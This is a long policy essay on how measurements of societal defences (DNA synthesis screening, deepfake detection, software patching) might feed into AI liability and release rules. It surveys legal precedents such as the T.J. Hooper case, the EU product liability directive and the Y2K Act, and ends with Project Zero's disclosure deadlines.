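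Repairs to screening programs have continued. Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, reports a test of four updated programs on AI-redesigned sequences broken into short pieces. Two reliably detected pieces as short as 50 nucleotides, and upgrades improved the other two. The paper still calls for new methods. An opinion article in The Scientist, *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, explains that comparing sequences with known threats becomes less reliable when AI can change a sequence while preserving what it does.

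A legislator could easily misread the 97%, which measures detection by updated software, whereas the 36 of 38 measures what companies shipped. Suppose the companies that screen catch 97% of the dangerous orders they receive, and handle 80% of all orders. If dangerous orders were spread across companies in the same way as other orders, screening would stop about 78% of them. It would stop a smaller share if buyers looked for companies that don't screen, as a determined buyer would.

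### Measuring without helping attackers

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) proposes targets for 2030 that a legislature could borrow. More than 80% of companies selling synthetic DNA or benchtop machines should screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers should correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic red-team tests. These percentages count companies, so a tiny supplier counts as much as one that fills half the market's orders. Counting companies is reasonable when an attacker can pick the supplier, but a regulator would also need the share of orders screened to know how much ordinary trade the checks cover.

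Another of their targets is enough secrecy that a bad actor can't easily tell which providers might let an order through. This is harder to reconcile with a legal trigger. Suppose ten out of 100 suppliers would ship a dangerous order. A buyer who chose a supplier at random would have a 10% chance of success and a 90% chance of attracting attention. A buyer who had read a public table of test results would choose one of the ten.

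A developer whose liability depended on the results would want to see and challenge them, and so would the victims. One solution is to publish the national pass rate and give each supplier's results only to the regulator and, under seal, to a court. The public would then have to trust the regulator's choice of tests. A public list of approved suppliers creates a milder version of the problem, since buyers can see which companies aren't on it.

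The U.S. Senate bill would give Congress a yearly count of companies that had passed verification, but it doesn't expressly require a count of all the companies that should have. If 60 suppliers passed, nobody could tell from that number whether there were five other suppliers or 500. A law that used coverage as a trigger would need a register of suppliers and benchtop machines, including machines already in laboratories.

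### Why biology has no patch

A screening company can update its software for every customer at once, but nobody can give a whole population immunity at once. If someone releases a virus to which people have no immunity, better screening will make the next one harder to build but won't help those already exposed.

Vaccines are the closest biological equivalent to a software patch, but they take much longer to deliver. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Moderna settled on a vaccine design within days. Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine, made by Pfizer and BioNTech, 326 days after the sequence was published. Trials and manufacturing took most of that time, and billions of people then had to wait for doses. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, wants to cut the 326 days to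 100. An AI model that designed a vaccine in an hour would hardly shorten the wait unless trials, manufacturing and distribution also became faster.

Laboratories can detect outbreaks earlier by looking for unusual pathogens in patients' samples and in wastewater. If infections double every four days, detecting an outbreak 20 days sooner means detecting it five doublings sooner, with one thirty-second as many cases. But a warning helps only if hospitals and governments act on it. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats COVID-19 as a stress test of American biological monitoring and has separate chapters on detection, response and resilience.

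Stockpiles are quicker, because a hospital with good respirators in its storeroom can protect staff against an airborne virus before anyone has identified it. Stored vaccines work only against diseases that someone anticipated, such as smallpox. Supplies also run down. American officials handed out most of the national stockpile's N95 respirators during the 2009 influenza pandemic and never fully replaced them, so the country began 2020 with far too few.

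The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announces up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments to strengthen British defences. Its *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) includes a new approach to surveillance. Gronvall wants more of this sort of investment, in vaccines and hospital preparedness, because screening is only one of many defences. An index should measure results rather than spending, such as how many days laboratories take to detect a simulated outbreak, or how many weeks a hospital's supply of respirators would last.

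### What 153 novices could do

How much these defences matter to a release decision depends partly on how much an AI model helps people who could not do the work without it. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants attempted tasks that together resembled producing a virus from DNA.

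In the AI group, 5.2% of participants (about four people) completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% (about five people) of those with only the internet. The difference was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet-only group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

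This trial is better evidence than a written test, because people can answer questions about laboratory work and still be unable to do it. Its comparison with the internet also measures marginal risk directly. But so few participants finished that the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate, so the result is compatible with both no effect and a fairly large one.

The study's date also limits its findings. Participants did their laboratory work in the summer of 2025, using the models then available. Models have improved a great deal since then, and people have become better at using them. A newer model might give clearer instructions or diagnose a failed experiment from a photograph, but novices might still be held back by their lack of manual skill. Only another trial could settle this. The study also doesn't show how much AI helps trained biologists, who may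 already have the manual skills and need help with something else.

A trial like this takes months to run and analyse, while developers release new models every few months. A statute that required a laboratory trial before every release would delay many harmless models, and one that relied on the latest published trial would usually be using results from models that people had stopped using. A regulator could run small trials continuously and use written and simulated tests to decide which new models needed a full one.

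### Three ways to detect synthetic media

Some methods of detecting AI-made media could also help with biology. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, an early Google DeepMind system that hides a watermark in AI-designed proteins without impairing their function. A DNA company could look for the watermark when screening orders. An unmarked protein wouldn't necessarily be safe, because its designer might have used a tool that doesn't add a watermark. Watermarks in pictures and sound have the same weakness.

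Classifiers work without cooperation from whoever made the file. Engineers train a program on genuine and fake examples until it picks up differences, such as odd textures in a face or missing breaths in a voice. The program then scores new files for these differences. Classifiers do worse on fakes from generators that weren't in their training data, and compression or a noisy telephone line can erase the differences they rely on.

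Chandra and colleagues (2025) measured this drop in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* by testing leading open-source detectors on fakes that had circulated online in 2024. A standard measure of how well the detectors separated fake from real was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on older benchmarks, which no longer resembled the fakes in circulation. Commercial detectors did better but still fell short of human forensic analysts.

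A watermark is a hidden pattern that the generator adds to its output. For images, this might be a faint change spread across the pixels, and for text a slight preference for certain words. A detector designed for that pattern can be very accurate when the file is intact. But users of open-weight models can often switch the watermark off, and others can try to damage it. *UnMarker* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2025) describes an attack that needs no knowledge of the watermark. It cut detection to 43% against the most resilient system tested.

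Provenance records instead document where a file came from. Under the main standard, Content Credentials, a camera or editing program attaches a signed record of the file's origin and edits. Altering the file without updating the record breaks the signature. But taking a screenshot discards the record, and many genuine files never had one. A valid signature also proves only what the device recorded. In 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for its system after a user got a camera to sign an image it had not captured.

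### Accuracy and coverage

Suppose a classifier catches 90% of fake videos and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones. A platform runs it on a million videos, of which 1% are fake. The classifier will flag 9,000 fakes and 49,500 genuine videos, so about 85% of its warnings will be wrong. A test with equal numbers of real and fake videos would hide this problem. The platform might label only the most suspicious videos, but it would then miss more fakes.

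Many fakes never reach the classifier. If it detects 90% of the fakes it checks, but only 40% of fakes circulate on platforms that use it, and those platforms label half of the fakes they detect, viewers will see a warning on 18% of fakes (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5). A cloned voice on an ordinary telephone call would probably get no warning, however accurate the classifier is.

Audits have found gaps of this sort. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that it wasn't real, and it put the notice in the video's description, where few would look. In a larger audit that year, the publication Indicator found that platforms labelled about 30% of 516 AI-generated posts. In the *Post*'s test, the generator had attached the credentials, but the information was lost or hidden after the file left the developer's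 control.

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a form that machines can detect. The marks must be as effective and robust as is technically feasible. People and organisations that use AI to make deepfakes must generally disclose this. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to give systems already on the market until 2 December to comply with the marking duty. Under that deal, the deadline has just passed, so it is too early to judge compliance.

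A draft code of practice from December 2025 recommended combining several techniques for marking AI-generated content because none is enough alone. Even perfect compliance would not cover fakes from generators whose makers ignore European law. Many platforms also don't show people the marks, so measuring developers' compliance would overstate how well viewers are protected.

### Which measurements could support a legal trigger

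| | Biology | Synthetic media |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of repair | Months for screening software; up to a year or more for a new vaccine | Often weeks for a detector; much longer for public habits and platform practice |
| Reversibility of harm | Deaths are permanent and an outbreak may be impossible to recall | Platforms can remove or correct a fake, but victims may not recover money or reputation |
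| Quality of measurement | Mock orders can test real suppliers, but registers are incomplete and detailed results must stay secret | Tests date quickly, and nobody knows how many fakes circulate |

DNA screening is a better candidate than software patching because a regulator can send mock orders to real suppliers, including the smallest, and count how many ship them. It has no equally simple way to check whether thousands of hospitals have installed a patch. Once NIST's tests are running and a register covers private suppliers, a legislature could use the results to limit access to AI tools for designing proteins or viruses. American policy can't yet support this because it won't take full effect until October 2027 and covers only federally funded buyers.

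Even then, good screening should loosen limits only on capabilities whose misuse would require an order from a supplier. It wouldn't justify releasing a model that helped someone alter a virus already in a laboratory. It also wouldn't reduce the damage once an outbreak began, so a trigger for pandemic risks would need separate minimums for surveillance, protective equipment and vaccine production, all of which must be met. Since nobody can undo a pandemic, the trigger should tighten limits after one bad round of tests but loosen them only after several good ones.

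The law can't yet base developers' liability on how well synthetic media is detected. A developer could cite a classifier's 90% accuracy even if viewers saw warnings on fewer than a fifth of fakes. Regular audits like Indicator's would better support a duty on platforms to preserve and display marks, since platforms control whether the labels appear. For cloned voices, the share of banks that confirm large transfers through a second channel would be a more useful measure, because this check protects customers even when no software recognises the fake.

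## Find legal precedents for tying duties to available protection

Suppose mock orders showed that almost every DNA supplier now refuses dangerous requests. A legislature that wanted to ease the rules for AI developers in response would have to explain why that is fair, usually by citing laws that work similarly. Many laws tie people's duties to the protection available, but the law treats protection that a factory installs, such as filters, very differently from protection that its neighbours provide for themselves, such as closing their windows.

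### Precautions the defendant could have taken

In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York. They passed a safe anchorage in fair weather, a gale blew up the next day, and each tug lost a barge. A government station had been broadcasting forecasts twice a day, and the masters of four other tows had taken shelter partly because of those forecasts. The two tugs missed them because their radios, which belonged to the crews, didn't work. Only one company on the coast supplied radios to its tugs.

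In *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand (1932) held a tug owner liable for not equipping its tugs with working radios, even though this was not standard practice in the trade. Radios were cheap and fairly reliable, and a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". An AI developer could therefore lose a negligence case for failing to check how quickly software flaws are patched before a release, even if no other developer checks either.

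The radio was worth carrying only because the government broadcast forecasts, so better public protection increased what the tug owner had to do. The same could happen with watermarks. Watermarking AI-made video achieves little while no platform checks for watermarks, but once every platform does, a developer would struggle to justify leaving them out. Fast patching has the opposite effect, because it leaves less harm for the developer's own safeguards to prevent. A rule that relaxed developers' duties whenever any defence improved would therefore suit patching, but it would wrongly relax the duty to watermark.

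American product law uses similar reasoning about design. In many states, someone who claims a product's design was defective must show that the maker could have reduced the danger with a reasonable alternative. A power saw without a guard may be acceptable while every known guard jams the blade, but defective once a good guard exists. If courts treated AI models as products, a developer would be more likely to lose such a case once a rival had a filter that blocked attacks without hindering repairs.

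Pollution law ties duties to available protection through regulation. Under the Clean Water Act, American factories must at least meet limits based on the best technology that their industry can afford, even if the river they discharge into is clean. The Environmental Protection Agency reviews those limits as technology improves.

In all these examples, progress makes the duty stricter, whereas a defence-linked rule would loosen it as defences improve. Both effects can occur at once. Suppose a misuse filter costs a developer $10 million a year and prevents $6 million of harm, so a court that compares the two would not require it. Two years later, the filter costs $1 million and, because hospitals have learned to patch faster, prevents only $2 million of harm. The same court would now find a developer without the filter negligent, even though society is better defended. A statute that relaxed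 the developer's duties because patching had improved would not account for the filter's lower price.

### Europe's new product liability law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof of fault, and it counts software as a product. It applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the manufacturer knew (European Union, 2024, preamble).

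Under Europe's previous law, from 1985, the test was whether a flaw was discoverable when the product went into circulation. The new law also covers the period in which the manufacturer controls the product, which includes any time it can still supply updates. This matters a great deal now that AI can find flaws with little effort. Perhaps nobody could have found a certain flaw in a hospital records program when it went on sale. If a publicly available model can now find it in an afternoon, a manufacturer that still issues updates will have trouble calling it undiscoverable. Staged access complicates this, because a company without early access could argue that the necessary knowledge was not yet accessible, and no court has had a chance to decide the question.

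Courts have read this defence narrowly. In 2001 an English court applying the 1985 law held blood authorities liable for infecting patients with hepatitis C, although for part of the period no test could show which bags carried the virus. The court rejected the defence because the authorities knew that some bags were infected. A developer that had publicly warned about misuse of its model could hardly claim that the danger was undiscoverable.

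In the hospital example, though, the obvious defendant under the directive is the company that wrote the flawed records program. A model that finds flaws when asked is working as intended, and a victim would have to persuade a court that the model lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider all the circumstances, so either side might cite the state of hospitals' defences. An injured patient could sue under the directive, but the hospital could not recover its own losses, because the directive compensates only natural persons and excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes.

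A manufacturer is still fully liable when a criminal exploited the flaw, but it may owe less if the injured person negligently failed to install an update. A patient doesn't install the hospital's updates, and the hospital's failure to install them does not reduce the patient's claim, because the hospital is a third party. Under the preamble, however, a manufacturer is not liable for a lack of updates if the owner failed to install one. That exception probably protects the manufacturer only when the product became unsafe after its sale. If the flaw was in the original code, the product was arguably defective from the start, whatever the hospital did later.

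The directive also bars national legislatures from capping damages and from making its liability rules stricter or more lenient, except where it allows them to. A German statute that halved developers' product liability whenever hospitals patched quickly would be unlawful. The main exception lets a country remove the legal defence based on scientific knowledge for particular categories of product, which can only increase liability. National negligence law falls outside the directive, so it could still tie liability to society's defences. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which may include some open-weight models.

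### Careless victims and other people's crimes

Comparative fault reduces a hospital's claim if the hospital was careless. It takes account of protection that the defendant doesn't control, but only the claimant's own. It also works in the opposite direction to the proposal, because weak defences reduce what the developer owes.

In the *T.J. Hooper* case, how much the victims could recover depended on whether they were responsible for the barges' poor condition. The lost barges were leaky and their pumps failed, and Hand thought sound barges would probably have survived. The tug owner therefore had to pay only half of the barge owner's loss. The owners of the coal, like the owner of the flour in *Carroll Towing*, could recover in full, from either the tug or the barge. Hand added that a careful master doesn't expose a tow to every danger that a sound one would survive. By the same reasoning,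 a developer could not escape a patient's claim by showing that a well-run hospital would have withstood the attack.

A related doctrine, avoidable consequences, prevents victims from recovering losses they could reasonably have avoided after the injury. If a hospital discovers a break-in, ignores the repair its supplier offers and suffers a second break-in, the defendant does not have to pay for the second.

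Under the thin-skull rule, a victim's weakness does not reduce damages if it is nobody's fault. Someone who carelessly knocks over a person with brittle bones must pay for every fracture, even if most people would only have been bruised. Damages are therefore larger when victims are fragile, and no official has to measure how fragile the population is.

Courts have also had to decide when people should be held liable for crimes they made easier. They are reluctant to burden ordinary trade. Ramakrishnan notes that car dealers have no duty to find out whether their customers have valid driving licences. Courts have also generally refused to impose strict liability on sellers of dangerous items, as opposed to users.

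Three decisions by California's Supreme Court show that the surroundings can matter in these cases. In 1954 the court refused to hold a motorist liable after a thief took a car with the key in it and hit someone. A year later it allowed claims over an unlocked bulldozer that drunken young men had started and could not stop. In 1964 it held that a jury could blame the owner of a two-ton truck, left overnight with the key inside, for a crash caused by a thief. Most people did not know how to drive such a truck safely, and the owner had left it in an area frequented by drunks and people with little respect for the law.

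The truck case comes close to the proposal, because the owner's duty depended on a neighbourhood that the owner did not control. The owner might have owed no duty on a quieter street. But the court considered how many people were likely to steal the truck, not how well pedestrians could protect themselves. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be the number of capable criminals looking for such a model. A court could consider that number without an index of patching.

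In 1970 a federal appeals court in Washington held a landlord responsible after a robber attacked a tenant in a hallway of a large apartment building. The building had lost its doorman and most of its other security while robberies in its hallways increased, and the court reasoned that tenants could not guard the hallways themselves. Applied to AI, this reasoning would require a developer to watch for misuse of a hosted model, because nobody else can do this as well. It gives little reason to hold the developer responsible for unpatched hospital computers, which hospitals and their suppliers can fix.

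### Items that rivals already supply

Under American export controls, a restriction can be loosened for reasons outside the exporter's control. The Commerce Department may find that buyers in a restricted country can already get items of comparable quality from foreign suppliers, in large enough quantities to make the American restriction ineffective. In July 1989 the department relied on such a finding to lift controls on a class of desktop computers, despite objections from the Pentagon.

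Under the law at the time, the president could keep controls in place on national security grounds despite the finding, but then had to negotiate with the supplying countries to cut off the supply. Unless the negotiations succeeded, the controls could last only six months, or 18 if the president certified progress.

This is a good precedent for ending limits on an AI model once attackers have an equivalent. Its three conditions would translate fairly easily. A regulator would ask whether the rival model performs as well on the dangerous task, whether attackers can get it, and whether they can afford to run it at scale. An open-weight model that needs a data centre might fail the last condition. The fixed period for negotiation is also worth copying, because officials get one chance to stop the spread and, if they can't, have to admit that the control has failed.

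The test does not measure defences, however. Soviet buyers could get the computers whether or not anyone in the West was safer. A rule tied to defences would need a separate reason to loosen when defences improve but attackers still have no equivalent.

Tort law similarly exempts activities in common use from one form of strict liability, because an influential restatement of American law says they cannot count as abnormally dangerous. Ramakrishnan expects the argument for this kind of strict liability to weaken as dangerous AI capabilities spread. But the common-use rule would reward developers for releasing such models before courts had settled the question, since every release makes the activity more common. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence for a better reason. Once many attackers have powerful models, one more release may help defenders more than attackers, and negligence can take that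 benefit into account.

### Laws that limit liability to get help

Congress has several times changed liability because it wanted companies to repair a hazard or supply something that they might otherwise have withheld.

| Law | What triggers it | Who decides | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y2K Act (1999) | A computer's failure to handle dates around the year 2000 | Courts | Companies get time to make repairs before a lawsuit, and most pay only for their own share of the fault |
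| SAFETY Act (2002) | An act of terrorism involving an approved protective product or service | The Department of Homeland Security | The seller's liability stops at the insurance it must carry, with no punitive damages |
| Vaccine injury law (1986) | An injury from a vaccine on an official list | Special masters at a federal court | A tax on vaccines pays for injuries without proof of fault, and manufacturers have broad protection |
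| Price-Anderson Act (1957) | A nuclear accident | Courts, and a nuclear regulator for the worst accidents | Operators share the cost up to a cap, and cannot use most legal defences after the worst accidents |

The Y2K Act is the most relevant precedent for software. Many older programs stored years as two digits, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. A U.S. Senate committee report cited a Lloyd's of London estimate that litigation in the United States alone would cost more than $1 trillion. By March 1999 the consulting firm Gartner had counted 790 letters demanding compensation, up from 11 in early 1998, according to FindLaw's *Litigation Already Underway* (1999). Congress worried that skilled companies were avoiding repair work for fear of being sued if something went wrong.

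The U.S. *Y2K Act* (1999) required anyone planning to sue for damages to send the company a detailed notice first. The company then had 30 days to explain what it would do. If it offered a repair or mediation, it got another 60 days to complete it, and the deadline for suing was suspended in the meantime. If it ignored the notice, it could be sued without further delay.

Under the Act, plaintiffs could not recover losses they should have avoided, given what they knew or ought to have known about the problem. The duty to avoid losses therefore began before the failure. A business that received a free repair in October 1999 but didn't install it could not collect for a January breakdown that the repair would have prevented. The nearest equivalent today would be a hospital that ignored a published software patch. The Act also capped punitive damages against small companies at $250,000 or three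 times the compensation, whichever was less.

These limits on liability did not apply to claims for personal injury or wrongful death, so a patient injured by a failed hospital device could sue as before. The Act also temporarily barred lenders from foreclosing on homeowners whose mortgage payments were disrupted by a date failure. Companies that missed certain federal monitoring or reporting requirements because of a date failure could avoid penalties only if they had made a good-faith effort to prevent it and told the regulator within 72 hours. That exemption lasted 15 days at most and expired in June 2000. The rest of the Act covered only failures before 2003.

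The Y2K problem led to far fewer lawsuits than expected. The General Accounting Office's *Federal and State Court Cases That Invoked the Y2K Act* (2000) identified 95 cases, 42 of which were recent enough for the Act to apply. Parties had invoked it in only 18. Ten of those involved disputes over whether a state or federal court should hear the case, ten involved challenges to class actions, and six involved the provisions for settling out of court. The count may be too low, because most courts did not track such cases.

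This is weak evidence that the Act worked. The president signed it in July 1999, a little over five months before the deadline, and many large companies had already been repairing their systems for years. Few serious failures occurred, so there was less to sue about. Notices under the Act may have settled many disputes, but the General Accounting Office could not tell how often people sent them or how often they led to a repair. The 790 demand letters show that people were already complaining to companies before Congress required it.

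The date problem was also easier to legislate for than AI misuse, because everyone knew when it would arrive and the company that received a notice could usually repair its own product. An AI developer can close a criminal's account or improve a filter after a warning, but it can't repair the hospital's records program. A notice-and-repair period would therefore suit the company that wrote the program better than the developer of the model that found the flaw. Attackers can also strike during that period, before the company has replied to the notice.

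Congress passed the SAFETY Act after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when companies feared ruinous lawsuits if a scanner or security service failed to stop another attack. The Department of Homeland Security reviews a product in advance, and a seller that gets the highest level of approval gains a defence that victims can overcome only by proving fraud or wilful misconduct in the application. The department has approved hundreds of products and services, so companies evidently value the protection, but this doesn't show how many of those products would have existed without it.

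Courts have had almost no chance to apply the Act's limits. After a gunman fatally wounded 60 people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017, the hotel company MGM asked courts to rule that the Act protected it, because its security contractor had approved status. MGM later agreed to pay up to $800 million to settle the victims' claims, and no court decided whether the Act protected it. The European Union's directive takes almost the opposite approach to protective products. If a product exists to prevent damage, its failure to do so counts towards finding it defective.

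The evidence is better for vaccines. In the early 1980s, lawsuits over the whooping-cough vaccine drove manufacturers out of the market and raised fears of shortages. Congress responded by creating a fund, financed by a tax on each dose, which has paid out more than $5 billion. Injured people must apply to the fund before they can sue a manufacturer. If their injury appears on an official table and began within the time listed there, they don't have to prove that the vaccine caused it. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that the law also bars claims that a manufacturer should have designed a safer vaccine.

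Ramakrishnan cites research that credits the law with reviving the vaccine market, encouraging new vaccines and partly stabilising prices. The scheme has served injured people less well. Congress wanted decisions within 240 days, but many claims have taken years. Because the fund pays regardless of how well a vaccine was designed, improvements in design depend more on pressure from regulators. Vaccine makers cannot sell a product until a regulator has approved it, so an AI developer that asked for similar treatment would have to accept close supervision in return.

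The Price-Anderson Act shows that temporary relief from liability can last for decades. In the 1950s, power companies would not build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them, and insurers had no experience of the risk. Congress capped liability at $560 million and agreed that the government would pay up to $500 million of that. It expected insurers to know enough to take over after ten years. Congress has since extended the Act repeatedly, most recently to 2065.

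The terms have become less generous to the industry over time. The government no longer covers a share of the compensation, and every reactor operator must contribute after a serious accident, which brings the total available to about $16 billion. This gives operators a financial reason to worry about safety at one another's plants. If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", victims no longer have to prove negligence. The commission declined to declare one after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, although insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

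The Act probably helped get reactors built. The Supreme Court accepted in 1978 that certain plants would probably not have gone ahead without it. But no accident has ever reached the cap, so nobody knows how well the Act would compensate the victims of one that did. The Act also weakens the deterrent against the worst accidents, because operators pay nothing more for harm beyond $16 billion.

All four laws gave companies relief from liability when defences were poor or the danger was new, because Congress needed the companies' help. A defence-linked rule would instead give relief when defences were already good. The precedents therefore better support giving a developer some protection from lawsuits in return for helping defenders during a head start. They offer little support for protecting a developer that releases a capability widely after others have improved the defences.

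### Owing less because strangers are safer

None of the statutes or judgments described here reduces what someone owes an injured person just because people in general have become harder to hurt. Ordinary negligence law could do so under the Hand test, but only case by case, based on evidence about the defendant and the people it put at risk.

American product law lets drug makers rely on someone else's protection. They can usually satisfy their duty to warn patients by adequately warning the prescribing doctor. But this rule doesn't depend on how careful doctors are as a group, and a patient whose doctor ignores the warning can sue the doctor. The drug maker also has to get the warning to the doctor. An AI developer does something similar when it tells a software supplier about a flaw, but not when it merely notices that hospitals are patching faster.

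American air-pollution permits are the closest precedent. Under the Clean Air Act, a large new plant's duties vary with the measured air quality in its area, which depends mainly on other people's factories and cars. Where the air meets national standards, the plant must install the best available controls, taking cost into account. Where it doesn't, the plant must match the lowest emissions similar plants have achieved, with little regard to cost, and secure cuts in pollution elsewhere. In the areas with the worst ozone, it generally has to secure 1.5 tons of cuts for each ton it adds. A plant there can also count as large if it emits as little as 10 tons a year of ozone-forming pollutants, compared with 100 in areas with milder problems.

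Before an area can return to the easier rules, the state must show that the air improved because of permanent and enforceable cuts in emissions, rather than a windy summer, and it must have an approved plan to keep the air clean for at least ten years. A drafter could borrow this condition for AI, so that one good year of patching would not loosen a limit on release. Software defences would be harder to certify, because new programs bring new flaws and no regulator controls most of the organisations that have to install the patches.

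Even this precedent supports only the restriction form of the proposal. In 2013 a federal appeals court allowed neighbours of a coal-fired power station in Pennsylvania to sue over ash and odours that reached their homes, even though the station was already subject to the Clean Air Act and its permits. Cleaner air can make a plant easier to build, but it doesn't reduce what the owner owes the people the plant harms.

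## Learn from deadlines for disclosing software flaws

Security researchers have faced a similar decision for decades. Someone who finds a flaw in a widely used program must decide how long to keep it secret, because the information would help the vendor (the company or project that makes the software) repair the flaw and help criminals exploit it. Publishing at once warns users but also tells attackers. The researcher can instead tell only the vendor and wait for a patch, however long it takes, or tell the vendor privately and publish on a fixed date.

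In coordinated disclosure, researchers tell the vendor about a flaw first and hold back the details while it works on a patch. In the older form, the vendor decided how long this took. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that searches for unknown flaws in Google's and other companies' products, says its researchers had tried this approach for over a decade. Many fixes took more than six months, and vendors never fixed some flaws.

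### Why a deadline can work better

In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) model a public body that chooses how long to keep a flaw secret and a vendor that chooses when to patch it. Patching quickly costs the vendor more, while patching slowly gives attackers more time to find the flaw themselves. The vendor bears only part of its users' losses, so if nobody threatens to publish the flaw, it usually patches later than would be best for society. Publication would increase those losses, including the vendor's share, so the threat makes the vendor patch sooner.

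As an invented example, suppose a vendor can patch a flaw in 180 days for $1 million, 90 days for $2 million or 30 days for $5 million. While the flaw is secret, attackers who find it independently cost users an average of $20,000 a day. After it is published, attackers cost users $100,000 a day until the patch arrives. The vendor bears a quarter of users' losses, for example through lost customers, and chooses whichever patch date costs it least.

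| Policy | Day the vendor patches | Users' losses | Losses plus cost of patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | 90 | $9 million | $11 million |
| Wait for the patch | 180 | $3.6 million | $4.6 million |
| Publish on day 90 | 90 | $1.8 million | $3.8 million |
| Publish on day 30 | 90 | $6.6 million | $8.6 million |

Without a deadline, patching on day 180 costs the vendor $1.9 million (the patch plus a quarter of users' losses), compared with $2.45 million for day 90. A 90-day deadline raises the cost of waiting until day 180 to $3.7 million, so the vendor patches on day 90. A 30-day deadline works badly because missing it costs the vendor $3.65 million and meeting it costs $5.15 million, so the vendor misses it and leaves users exposed to a publicly known flaw for 60 days.

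The best deadline therefore depends on how fast defenders can work, and faster attacks justify a shorter deadline only if defenders can meet it. Suppose AI helps attackers find secret flaws and doubles the losses before publication to $40,000 a day. If a 30-day patch still costs $5 million, cutting the deadline from 90 days to 30 raises the total cost from $5.6 million to $9.2 million. If AI also lowers the cost of that patch to $3 million, the vendor meets the shorter deadline and the total falls to $4.2 million.

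Secrecy must also protect users, and *The Oracle's Gambit* lists three conditions for this. Attackers must not already know about the flaw, the vendor must patch it before attackers find it, and users must install the patch before attackers can work out the flaw from it. AI makes all three harder to meet. For example, attackers attacked WordPress sites within two days of its patch.

*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* offers a rival model in which releasing a patch is itself a disclosure, because the patch reveals the flaw to attackers and some users decide not to bother installing it. In that model, disclosure can be the best policy only if attackers could have searched for unknown flaws with little effort. AI makes that condition easier to meet. However, an older study by Rescorla, cited in *The Oracle's Gambit*, found no clear statistical evidence that finding and disclosing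 flaws made software substantially better.

### How Project Zero changed its deadline

Project Zero originally published a flaw once the vendor had fixed it or 90 days had passed. After it published flaws that Apple and Microsoft had not fixed in time, it added a 14-day grace period for vendors that had already scheduled a patch, according to MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015).

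Later changes gave users more time to install patches. ITPro's *Google's Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures* describes a 2020 trial in which the team waited the full 90 days to publish details, even if the vendor patched the flaw sooner. From 2021 it published them 30 days after the patch, provided the vendor had met the deadline. Willis (2025) announced another trial, in which the team would name the vendor and product within about a week of reporting a flaw but keep the details secret.

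On 13 November 2026, Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced a much simpler rule. Project Zero now publishes every flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a patch exists. The period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Project Zero has dropped the grace period and the extra 30 days. It still makes exceptions for flaws that attackers are already using, flaws that others have made public and flaws whose vendors ask for publication. It may also grant rare extensions, as it did when it gave 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two sets of processor flaws.

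The new rule rewards fast patching more than the old one did. Under the old policy, a flaw patched on day 47 was published on day 77, and one patched on day 83 was published on day 113, so users had 30 days to install the patch in both cases. Now both flaws become public on day 90, which gives the faster vendor's users 43 days and the slower vendor's users seven.

Silvanovich gives three reasons for the change, all involving AI. First, attackers find and exploit flaws faster, and are more likely to find the same ones as Project Zero. Second, they can work out a flaw from its patch so quickly that the extra 30 days gave users a "false sense of secrecy". Third, Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, so it can no longer negotiate with vendors over each one. It will still track whether vendors have fixed flaws, but the publication date won't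 depend on whether they have.

The severity of a flaw won't affect the date either, because it doesn't change how likely attackers are to find the flaw. This is an odd argument on its own, since severity does change how much harm attackers do, and Hand's test of reasonable care multiplies the likelihood of harm by its size. The better argument is that if severe flaws had different deadlines, vendors would have a reason to dispute every severity rating.

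Vendors persuaded Project Zero not to cut the period to 30 days immediately. They warned that doing so would expose users while companies were still improving their repair processes, and that staff would fix the flaws Project Zero reported before more serious ones reported by others. Some vendors might also decide they could never meet the deadline and stop trying, much like the vendor in the example that prefers to miss day 30.

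### What vendors did under the old deadlines

Most vendors met the earlier deadlines. Between February 2015 and July 2025, they fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 during the grace period, according to Google Project Zero. The team published the remaining 60, about 3%, without a patch. Without the grace period, it would have published 298, or about 15%, if vendors had worked at the same speed.

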